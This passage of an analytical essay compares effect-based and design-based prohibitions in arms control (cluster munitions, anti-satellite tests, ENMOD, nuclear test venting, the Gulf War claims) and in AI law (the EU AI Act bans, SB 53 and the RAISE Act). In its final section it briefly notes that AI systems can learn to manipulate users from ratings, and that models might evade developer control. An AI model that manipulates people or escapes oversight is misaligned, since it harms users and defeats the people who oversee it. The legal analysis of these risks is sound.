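The important exception, in Article 2(2)(c), permits a munition that has five features "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms and be designed to detect and engage a single target object, such as a tank. It must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out.

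These features replaced the number of civilians harmed as the test for banning a weapon. The French F1 artillery shell has a self-destruct mechanism, but it scatters 63 submunitions of 244 grams each over at least 10,000 square metres. France withdrew it from service. The German SMArt 155 shell carries two larger submunitions that search for vehicles. Hulme still considered its status uncertain in 2009, but GICHD's 2016 guide lists it as permitted.

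The treaty's numerical limits were a practical compromise, based on technology that existed or that negotiators expected soon. No scientific study showed that a weapon becomes unsafe at ten submunitions rather than nine. The limits make compliance easy to check, but they don't match the harm exactly. For example, the treaty does not cover a barrage of ordinary shells that devastates the same area, or a bomb that releases submunitions of 25 kilograms.

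It is also unclear whether the convention would ban a weapon that had all five features but still left many unexploded submunitions. It would if the words about avoiding indiscriminate effects are a separate condition. But they more naturally explain why the features are required, so a state could probably keep the weapon until the parties amended the convention. A separate condition would also be hard to apply, because the convention does not define "indiscriminate area effects".

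The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 100 parties by April 2016. Riordan reports that about 130 countries condemned Syria's use of cluster munitions, which suggests that the ban has some influence on opinion outside its membership. It has not stopped Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is a party, from using the weapons in their war.

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, citing the threat from Russia. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A ban on possession does not allow a government to store a weapon only for an emergency. Under the cluster munitions convention, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so a government that fears invasion has to leave before a war starts. A ban only on harmful use would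 have allowed Lithuania to remain a party and stock the weapons, but because it permitted stockpiling, it would have done less to make other countries destroy their stocks.

### Banning anti-satellite weapons or the debris they create

Governments disagree about a similar choice for weapons in space. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of about 850 kilometres, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. A Russian test in 2021 created about 1,500. Such fragments can destroy any satellite they hit, including one that belongs to the country that carried out the test.

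A draft treaty that China and Russia first presented in 2008 and revised in 2014 would prohibit placing weapons in outer space. It defines a weapon as a space object produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. This definition is difficult to apply to a satellite with a robotic arm, which could repair another satellite or break it. The draft also does not prohibit developing or keeping ground-launched missiles, the type both countries have used in anti-satellite tests.

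The United States prefers to restrict tests. In April 2022 it promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the earth. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same promise. China and Russia voted against the resolution, which is not legally binding. Russia objected that it would leave existing weapons in place, which would favor countries that had already tested them.

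The table compares the two proposals with a hypothetical rule against causing any debris that stays in orbit for more than a year.

| What a state does | No weapons in space | No destructive missile tests | No long-lasting debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores an anti-satellite missile on land | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Puts an armed satellite into orbit | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tests a missile by firing it past a satellite | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
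| Destroys its own satellite in a test, and the debris stays up for decades | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Destroys its own satellite in a test, and the debris falls within weeks | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Loses control of an old satellite, which explodes in a high orbit | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

The test ban comes close to an effect-based rule, but it treats the destruction of the target as the harm, so no one has to count fragments or predict how long they will stay in orbit. It restricts low-altitude tests more strictly than the debris rule does, but it is much narrower because it does not cover accidents or weapons already in orbit.

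### When the effect stays in the text

Since at least 1868, negotiators have defined banned weapons by measurements instead of effects. Daoust and colleagues describe how Russia modified an exploding bullet to detonate inside a human body. The Tsar recognised the danger to troops and invited other states to discuss it. The resulting St Petersburg Declaration condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", but it banned only explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

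States first tried to limit the harm from anti-personnel mines in 1980 and 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could remain active. Most later decided that these rules were not enough, and in 1997 they banned all mines designed to explode when a person approaches or touches them.

Some bans do define the weapon by its effects, such as the 1980 protocol on non-detectable fragments, which refers to the injury they cause. The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams, but that limit eventually gave way to a rule based on effect because armies began firing small explosive rounds at aircraft and vehicles. The ICRC now describes the customary rule as a ban on using bullets that "explode within the human body" against people.

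Both of these rules restrict use. A government can promise not to use weapons that have a certain effect, and its lawyers can assess each weapon before soldiers fire it. A promise to destroy stockpiles is different, because someone has to decide which weapons to destroy before they have harmed anyone. This probably explains much of the pattern. It is not the whole explanation, because the laser protocol bans use and transfer but still depends on design. Its negotiators also needed to protect similar equipment that armies wanted to keep.

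The ICRC combines the two approaches in its proposals for autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention. It wants to ban those designed or used to target people, and any whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The second rule would apply regardless of a weapon's components, but reviewers would have to decide how much certainty is enough. The ICRC suggests "a reasonable degree of certainty", and says systems that incorporate machine learning are likely to fall short of it. If reviewers came to reject all such systems without testing their behaviour, the rule would in practice become another ban on a design.

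## How breaches are detected, attributed and judged

A reviewer can assess a weapon before it is used by relying on design documents and laboratory tests, but after harm has happened, somebody has to notice it, trace it to a state and decide whether it broke the rule. Under ENMOD, the UN Security Council in practice makes that decision, and five of its members have a veto. The Partial Test Ban Treaty does not assign the decision to anyone, so the United States and the Soviet Union accused each other of breaches for more than 20 years without a third party judging the claims.

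### ENMOD's complaints procedure

Under Article V of ENMOD (*Convention on the prohibition of military or any hostile use*, 1976), a party that suspects a breach can consult the other state directly or through the UN. It can also ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, which the Secretary-General must do within a month. The accused state cannot prevent this, which is probably the procedure's greatest strength.

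Every party, including the accused, may appoint an expert to the committee, which the Secretary-General or a representative chairs. Any expert can request information from governments and international organisations, but the experts have no power to enter a country or compel an answer. They can vote on procedure but not on substance, and their summary of the facts must include all the views and information they received. If Ukraine used this procedure over the Kakhovka dam, the experts could collect satellite images and seismic records. Their summary would also have to include Russia's account, and no majority could vote to reject it. Vöneky adds that the committee has no authority to decide whether a state has breached the treaty.

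A party with "reason to believe" that another is in breach may also complain to the Security Council, without going to the experts first. The complaint should include all possible evidence. The Council may then open an investigation, and every party has promised to cooperate with it. If the Council decides that a violation has harmed a party or is likely to, the other parties must provide or support assistance if that party asks. Article V does not mention penalties or compensation, although the general law of state responsibility still applies.

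The Council needs nine of its 15 votes to act, and any of its five permanent members can normally block a decision. Vöneky therefore calls ENMOD toothless against China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France also has a veto but never joined the treaty. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from some votes on a dispute to which it is a party, possibly including a vote to investigate, but Council members have rarely applied that rule.

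The procedure also depends on the victim suspecting a breach. ENMOD has no inspection system, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vöneky points out that if a government ran another secret programme like the Vietnam rainmaking and nobody reported it, the treaty would offer no way to discover it.

*Environmental modification ban faithfully observed, states parties declare* reports that at the first review conference in 1984, the parties noted with satisfaction that none of them had needed the provisions on complaints and verification. The committee of experts had never met by 2020, and no party appears to have complained to the Security Council. Governments may have consulted each other quietly, which would leave little public trace. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because a state that suspected a breach had little to gain from a procedure that its opponent could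 block.

### The same procedure under the Biological Weapons Convention

Much of ENMOD's procedure comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, under which states have used it. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. The parties met to consult, but the chairman reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because of the technical complexity and the time that had passed. The insect had spread through the Caribbean without being deliberately released, so its arrival in Cuba was weak evidence of an attack.

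Russia went further in 2022, when it accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the convention through biological research in Ukraine. *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (Arms Control Law, 2022) describes what followed. A formal consultative meeting in September ended without consensus on whether the allegations had merit. In October, Russia filed the first complaint any state had made to the Security Council under the convention, with a draft resolution to set up an investigative commission. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto.

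Most members evidently found the Russian evidence unconvincing, and the Council may well have been right not to act. But no impartial body had examined the evidence. A true accusation against a permanent member or its ally could have ended the same way, which makes it hard for a complaint to change anyone's mind.

### Fact-finding under Additional Protocol I

Article 90 of Additional Protocol I created the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body whose 15 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. It can investigate alleged grave breaches and other serious violations of the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions. Environmental destruction is not a grave breach, but damage above the Protocol's threshold would probably count as a serious violation.

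A chamber of seven people normally conducts an inquiry. Five are members of the commission, none of them from a country in the conflict, and each side may appoint one more. The chamber invites both sides to present evidence and may look for more itself. It reports its findings of fact with any recommendations, but cannot publish the report unless all the parties ask it to.

The commission differs from ENMOD's committee mainly in that independent people establish the facts. Its main weakness is that it needs the consent of the states involved. A state can accept the commission's authority in advance, but only towards other states that have done the same. More than 70 states have done so, including Ukraine. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019, so the commission could not investigate the Kakhovka dam without Russian agreement. In 2015 the commission offered to examine the American air strike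 on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but the American and Afghan governments did not accept.

The commission has existed since 1991 but carried out its first investigation only in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic travelling with monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE requested it under a special agreement, so it was not an Article 90 inquiry into one state's complaint against another. The investigators concluded that the vehicle had hit an anti-vehicle mine and that nobody had targeted the OSCE. Their mandate did not cover criminal responsibility.

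### Why the test ban stopped at underground explosions

The debris clause of the Partial Test Ban Treaty is a better test of an effect-based rule, because two technically capable governments watched each other's compliance closely. The clause was a by-product of a failure to agree on verification. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin argued in 1956 that a complete test ban needed no inspectors, because no country could hide a nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that in a country as large as the Soviet Union, only the largest explosions were certain to be noticed.

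In 1958 experts from both sides proposed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. They accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet government would allow no more than three visits a year, and the United States would accept no fewer than seven. The Soviet government also initially wanted a veto over all substantive operations of the control system, while the United States wanted fact-finding to be as automatic as possible.

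In July 1963 Premier Khrushchev proposed banning all nuclear tests except those underground, since each side could already monitor the air, space and the sea with its own equipment. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty within ten days of starting talks. It also covers peaceful nuclear explosions because, as Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained to President Kennedy, nobody could distinguish them from weapon tests without additional controls.

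The debris clause, which covered the underground tests, had a practical advantage because the prohibited debris was also the evidence of a breach. By definition, it appeared outside the testing state, where other governments could collect it without permission.

### How governments detected venting

Venting is the escape of radioactive gas or dust from an underground explosion into the air. Seismometers gave foreign governments the time and approximate place of an explosion. Aircraft and ground stations then drew air through filters, and laboratories checked the filters for fission products that decay quickly. Iodine-131, for example, loses half its radioactivity in about eight days, so any found on a filter could not have come from tests held years earlier. Analysts then checked whether the age of the material and the winds matched the time and place of the known explosion.

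The first serious case came in January 1965, when the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that it had detected seismic signals from a Soviet underground explosion near Semipalatinsk and, later, some venting connected with it. The amounts vented were too small to produce measurable exposures to people. The explosion, now known as Chagan, was an experiment in digging a reservoir, so it threw earth into the air on purpose.

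Officials disagreed about whether the spread of debris abroad was intentional. *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (Warner, 1965) describes a secret briefing that February at which Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called the test a deliberate violation. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had suggested it might have been an accident. Intent is irrelevant under the debris clause, but it mattered politically because an accident would give both governments a reason to let the case drop.

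Dobrynin compared the explosion with an American experiment that month in which engineers deliberately let a reactor called Kiwi destroy itself. According to the notes in the U.S. Department of State's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he quoted the treaty's ban on "any other nuclear explosion". Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, answered that the reactor had burned itself up and had not exploded in the ordinary sense. The two sides still had to argue about what kind of event had released the radioactivity into the air.

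### The notes of 1975 and 1976

By the 1970s the exchanges had become routine. In January 1975 American officials complained that they had collected debris from two Soviet tests of the previous year. They added in the note, printed in *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State* (1975), that recent American experience showed proper precautions could keep debris inside a country's borders. Moscow replied that it was taking measures to fulfil the treaty.

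That answer treated the clause as only a duty to try. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State* (1975), American diplomats rejected the answer in June and told the Soviet embassy that they expected the Soviet Union to succeed, not just try. The American reading was better, because the clause makes no exception for explosions carried out with care.

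The United States complained again in December, about three more tests. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State* (1975) counts 19 earlier Soviet explosions that the United States had raised since 1963, for a total of 22. In its reply of April 1976, translated in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* (1976), the Soviet Union denied any violation and accused the United States of releasing radioactive products beyond U.S. borders from two tests that year.

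The Soviet Union may have chosen its words carefully. The English text of the treaty prohibits causing debris "to be present" abroad, whereas the Soviet note described a ban on causing radioactive "fallout" there. With that wording, a government could argue that traces of gas or dust still drifting in the air had not fallen anywhere. American officials also chose their words carefully, calling the venting "inconsistent with" the treaty without directly alleging a violation.

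### Baneberry

The best-known American case is Baneberry, a 10-kiloton test in Nevada on 18 December 1970. Terhune, Glenn and colleagues (1979) gave the device's depth as 278 metres and concluded from calculations that the shock probably opened the fissure through which the gas escaped. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a radioactive cloud rose to about 8,000 feet and 86 workers were exposed to radiation.

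American officials traced the radioactivity as far as the Canadian border in Minnesota, and Canada reported detecting it on the other side. Keeny (1971), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, wrote that Canada's was the first such approach from any government except the Soviet one. The Canadian diplomats acknowledged that their readings were inconclusive, but thought the material probably came from Nevada because it was fresh. They spoke informally, made no formal protest and said that their government did not regard the event as a violation.

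That position is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text. If the debris came from Baneberry, it was outside American territory, and the clause sets no minimum amount. Canada was an ally and had found no danger to health, so it had little reason to pursue the matter. The Soviet Union also complained, although it did not claim to have detected anything from the test.

The clearest consequence came within the United States, where the Atomic Energy Commission suspended testing in Nevada while it reviewed what had gone wrong, at first until the end of January 1971 and then until at least March. The treaty was probably only part of the reason, because the commission also had its workers and the American public to consider.

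### Why the breaches had few consequences

Neither superpower had much interest in a public quarrel over venting. The National Security Archive quotes a State Department document that refers to a tacit "gentleman's agreement" against publicising it. Publicity could have strengthened opposition to all nuclear testing, which worried Washington more than it worried Moscow. Each government also knew that the other could accuse it in return.

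This restraint had broken down by 1987. After the Soviet Union resumed testing that February, the State Department publicly accused it of a breach. According to *Soviet N-test attacked*, American officials would not give details of the fallout because these would reveal how they had gathered the intelligence, so other governments had to take the charge on trust. The Soviet Union soon made its own formal protest, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tests Released Radioactive Isotopes, Soviets Say*. Its spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, argued that the isotopes must be American because no other state was testing at the time. Unless the dates were precise, this argument was weak, because the Soviet Union was testing again too.

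Reagan's report to Congress that December, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987), found that Soviet venting had violated the treaty on numerous occasions. The covering letter stated that no violation could be considered minor, but the report said that the material posed no calculable risk to health or the environment and that the violations had no apparent military significance. The treaty offered no penalty short of withdrawal, and a government would not abandon a useful treaty over breaches like these.

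The lack of a harm threshold therefore made a breach easy to define and, with good instruments, fairly easy to prove. It also meant that most provable breaches were too small for anyone to act on.

The clause may still have changed behaviour. In 1957, engineers carried out an early American underground test in an open shaft that let radioactivity escape, according to *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*. By 1989, they designed each test with several safeguards against leaks, and reviewers checked the plans. Guidelines in Nevada had begun to tighten before 1963, so the treaty can't explain all of the improvement. But it gave engineers on both sides a reason to bury devices well, even though nobody punished them for leaks.

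### A ban on every nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 drops the condition about debris. It prohibits any nuclear explosion anywhere, whatever its purpose or effects, so even a perfectly contained underground test is a breach. Investigators therefore need to establish only that an explosion took place, that it was nuclear and who carried it out.

The treaty's monitoring network is designed to detect the physical signals of an explosion. Of its 337 planned facilities, more than 300 were certified and operating by 2025.

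| Type of facility | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |
| Laboratory | 16 | Samples sent by the radionuclide stations |

North Korea's nuclear tests show why it helps to have several kinds of signal. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. In 2009 the network recorded a clear seismic signal but found no radioactive gas that it could link to the test. A station in Japan detected xenon almost two months after the 2013 test. Under a rule against radioactive debris abroad, investigators would have had no evidence of a breach in 2009, even though the seismic evidence of an explosion was strong.

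Seismic waves cannot by themselves prove that an explosion was nuclear. The treaty therefore allows on-site inspections of up to 1,000 square kilometres if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, so no single state has a veto. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. By 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 were not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

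For now, a preparatory commission in Vienna runs the network and sends the data to the signatories. It leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. This still improves on the situation in the venting disputes, because a small state can examine the same measurements as a superpower and does not have to rely on another country's secret intelligence.

### The Gulf War claims against Iraq

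The UN Compensation Commission carried out the most thorough examination of wartime environmental damage, working outside both ENMOD and Additional Protocol I. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss or damage from its unlawful invasion and occupation of Kuwait, "including environmental damage and the depletion of natural resources". The Council then set up the Commission in Geneva and funded it with a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

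Liability thus depended on the illegality of the invasion, not on the Protocol's harm threshold or what Iraqi commanders had expected. Claimants did not always have to show that Iraqi forces had caused the damage, because the commission's rules covered losses from military operations by either side. Iraq could therefore owe compensation for damage done by a coalition bomb.

Causation was still hard to prove. Claimants had to show that the damage resulted directly from the invasion, and a panel of three commissioners examined the scientific evidence with help from outside experts. Before the war, the Gulf had suffered other oil spills, and farmers had overgrazed some of the region's deserts. Where the invasion was one of several causes, the panel tried to hold Iraq responsible only for its share.

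Jordan's claim for damage to its rangelands was one of the more difficult cases. Refugees had arrived with large herds of sheep, goats and camels, which ate and trampled the vegetation. The panel accepted that this damage was a direct result of the invasion, even though Iraqi forces had not caused it themselves. It awarded about $160 million, much less than Jordan had asked for. It valued the loss by considering how much land Jordan would have to manage better, and for how long, to replace what the damaged rangeland would have provided.

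In 2001, before it decided the larger claims, the commission also awarded $243 million for monitoring and assessment studies, and claimants could later use the results as evidence. Claimants did not have to prove damage first, because the studies were meant to find out whether there was any. But the panel refused to pay for studies of purely speculative risks.

Governments submitted about 170 environmental claims for roughly $85 billion. The commission awarded about $5.3 billion, or 6 per cent. Some claims failed because claimants could not separate the war's effects from other causes, and others because the panel thought cheaper restoration would work as well or do less harm. Iraq finished paying all the commission's awards, environmental and otherwise, in early 2022.

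Critics objected that Iraq had too small a role in the proceedings. The arrangement would also be difficult to repeat, because Iraq had lost the war, no permanent member of the Security Council protected it, and the UN could take money from its oil sales. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a register of damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which can record environmental losses but cannot make Russia pay for them.

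### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review the legality of a new weapon as soon as they study or develop it, before it does any damage. Reviewers usually first ask whether a treaty bans that type of weapon. They then consider its expected effects under the general rules, including those on the environment. They may approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as a ban on using it near drinking water.

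Reviewers consider the normal and expected use of a weapon and do not have to imagine every possible misuse. This works well for effects that follow from the design, such as injury by fragments that X-rays cannot detect, but less well for the Protocol's environmental articles, because widespread and long-term damage usually depends on how many weapons an army uses and where. An ordinary explosive would pass a review even though soldiers could use it to set fire to 600 oil wells. The duty to review also covers new methods of warfare, so a plan to burn an oilfield could need a review, but armies are more likely to submit new weapons to lawyers than new plans.

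States also assess themselves in these reviews. The Protocol doesn't require a state to publish the result or show its evidence to others, and few governments have described their procedures in public. The United States, which is not a party, has conducted legal reviews of its weapons since the 1970s. A careful review can prevent a breach, but other states can't tell whether a review took place or was honest.

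### When an effect can be verified

Four conditions seem necessary for others to verify compliance with an effect-based rule. The first is that the harm leaves a distinct signal. A nuclear test does, because almost nothing else produces fresh fission products, but rainmaking does not, because heavy rain also occurs naturally. American officials could not measure the results of their own rainmaking over Southeast Asia, so North Vietnam would have had little hope of proving it from rain gauges.

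Investigators also need a baseline, meaning a record of conditions before the event. Seismologists have decades of earthquake data to compare with a suspected test. The Gulf War claimants often lacked good records of their soil, groundwater or public health before 1990, which is one reason the commission paid for studies.

The source must also be traceable. This was fairly easy for nuclear debris, since very few states were testing. The Kakhovka flood was unmistakable and the reservoir's earlier level was on record, yet the cause of the dam's collapse remains disputed. Vöneky suggests that a victim without access to the evidence should face a lower standard of proof, and cites a 2019 statement in which France, Germany and the United Kingdom blamed Iran for an attack on Saudi oil facilities because there was "no other plausible explanation". That standard helps against states that hide evidence,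 but it is risky where an accident or neglect is plausible, as with an old or damaged dam.

Finally, some body must be able to decide what the evidence means, and the accused state must not be able to stop it.

| Rule or body | Distinct signal | Baseline | Traceable source | Body able to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD | Often not, since storms and floods also occur naturally | Varies | Often difficult | Security Council, subject to veto |
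| Additional Protocol I, environmental articles | Usually, though long-term damage appears slowly | Often incomplete | Varies | Fact-finding only, with consent |
| Test ban's debris clause | Yes | Yes | Usually | None |
| Comprehensive test ban | Yes, above a certain size | Yes | Usually | Executive council, once in force |
| UN Compensation Commission | Yes for oil and soot, less so for illness | Incomplete | Council had already declared Iraq liable | Yes |

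The debris clause had the best scientific evidence of any effect-based rule in the table, but it produced no ruling. The Gulf War claims led to billions of dollars in awards, though they often rested on much poorer data. A body with authority to decide can handle uncertain evidence by reducing an award or commissioning another study, but better measuring instruments cannot replace such a body.

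## Effect-based prohibitions in AI law and in proposals for AI red lines

European regulators already have the authority to decide whether an AI system has had a prohibited effect. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI products, includes two bans on systems that distort people's behaviour and thereby cause significant harm. Both have applied since February 2025. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), national authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

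### Systems that distort behaviour

Article 5(1)(a) sets four conditions. Someone must place the AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour, which means impairing their ability to make an informed decision enough to change what they decide. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person or to others.

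Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits that vulnerability and causes the same distortion and harm as in Article 5(1)(a), but it requires no manipulative technique and no proof that the person's ability to decide was impaired. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation, although a system that exploits lonely people may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

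The Commission concludes from the words "or the effect" that an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient for a breach but not necessary. It describes a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to live healthily. If the chatbot pushes people to exercise without rest or water, and some of them can reasonably be expected to obey and have a heart attack, the provider has broken the law unless it took appropriate precautions. An AI system can also learn to manipulate people without anyone designing it to, for example because its training data contains many examples of manipulation, or because it learns from people's ratings and manipulating them earns higher scores.

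The word "purposefully" is an obstacle to this reading. The Commission applies it to the technique, which must be designed to undermine free choice or "objectively" aim to do so, whatever the provider wanted. But it also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions. It is hard to say when a habit that a system picked up in training stops being incidental. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission itself thinks that prohibitions with such heavy penalties should be interpreted narrowly, so a company could reasonably argue that an unplanned technique is not purposeful.

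### The causal link

An authority has to establish two causal links, one from the technique to the distorted behaviour and one from that behaviour to the harm. The Commission asks only that each link be plausible or reasonably likely, and neither the distortion nor the harm needs to have happened yet. The authority normally considers how the system would affect an average member of the targeted group. If the manipulation is tailored to individuals, the authority can consider the effect on a particular person instead.

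For the second step, the Commission wants authorities to ask whether the provider or user of the system could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and what they did to prevent it. Harm does not count if it results from outside causes that the provider or user could neither foresee nor control, such as events in someone's private life that bring on depression.

If a companion app persuaded a user to spend their savings on virtual gifts, the authority would have to separate the app's influence from the user's earlier spending habits, probably with evidence from other users and from the company's own tests. The Commission accepts that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not explain in which direction. If opacity counted in the company's favor, the company would have less reason to find out how its system influences people.

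The harm threshold is qualitative. Authorities weigh the harm's severity, scale, duration, reversibility and context, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually fall below the threshold. One person's death exceeds it, so it is far lower than the thresholds in ENMOD and Additional Protocol I.

Article 5(1)(a) still resembles ENMOD because it requires both an effect and a loosely defined technique. A general chatbot that invents a drug dose could kill a user without breaching the article. The Commission would not normally treat such an error as deception if the provider had warned users about the system's limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of medical settings. The article is closer to Additional Protocol I on intent, because it covers unintended harm but generally requires that someone could have foreseen it.

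### The ban on nudification apps

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a further prohibition to Article 5 of the AI Act. The prohibition covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

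The provider of such a system breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to generate the material. The provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses a system breaks the rule only if it does so to generate the material. The table applies these tests to invented cases involving adults who have not consented.

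| Case | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs is used for that | Breach | Breach |
| An image generator without filters produces the material from a simple request | Breach | Breach |
| The same generator has up-to-date filters, but a user finds an obscure way around them | Probably no breach | Breach |
| An advertising agency uses the unfiltered generator for ordinary pictures | Breach | No breach |
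| The agency accidentally receives an intimate image from the unfiltered generator | Breach | No breach |

Any users in the table are professional users, because the AI Act does not regulate people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home may commit a crime under national law but does not breach Article 5.

This ban is easier to apply than the one on manipulation because it prohibits the material itself. An authority doesn't have to show how the image affected anyone's decisions or how badly the victim suffered. It can also test a system before anyone is hurt, by entering ordinary requests and checking whether the material appears repeatedly. Like the test ban's debris clause, the rule sets no minimum level of damage. But the exception for safeguards makes the second provider test partly a duty of care, since a company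 with good filters can comply even if an occasional image gets through.

The ban depends on whether the system a provider releases will foreseeably generate such material, and its preamble expressly allows providers to develop the technical ability to do so. This distinction between capability and foreseeable output is difficult to maintain for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their files, and the company cannot monitor or correct those copies. Much will depend on how courts interpret "significant technical modification". Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

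Finding the providers may be harder than proving a breach. For the October 2026 policy brief *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found manipulated images still online for only eight. Most of the others appeared on pages that linked to nudification tools, or in search results for material that was no longer there or may never have existed.

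Shultz and colleagues complain that the EU's earlier rules applied only after the harm had occurred and relied on victims to find and report it. The new ban deals with the first problem by applying to the supply of the tools. It does less to reduce the reliance on victims, because most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. Fines may not deter these sites much either. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the two amounts, so an app with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

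### Catastrophe in Californian and New York law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act define much larger harms by their results. Both regulate developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York version, as quoted in the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, covers "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident that seriously injured 51 people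 and killed nobody would meet the casualty threshold, so summaries that mention only 50 deaths are misleading.

The definition also covers harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a model's faulty advice on water treatment poisoned 60 people, the incident would probably not count, however serious their injuries.

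Neither law prohibits causing a catastrophe. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists several kinds of incident defined by their results, including loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A developer would have complied with both laws if it had published everything required and reported a disaster on time, though the victims could still sue under other laws. Missing a deadline could put it in breach even if its model had caused no harm beyond the incident it failed to report.

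New York nearly enacted an actual ban, in a bill that its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An authority could have applied this rule before anyone was hurt, and developers would still have been free to train and possess the model.

The final RAISE Act does not include the ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to replace much of the bill's text. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on that understanding, and the amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amended law takes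 effect on 1 January 2027.

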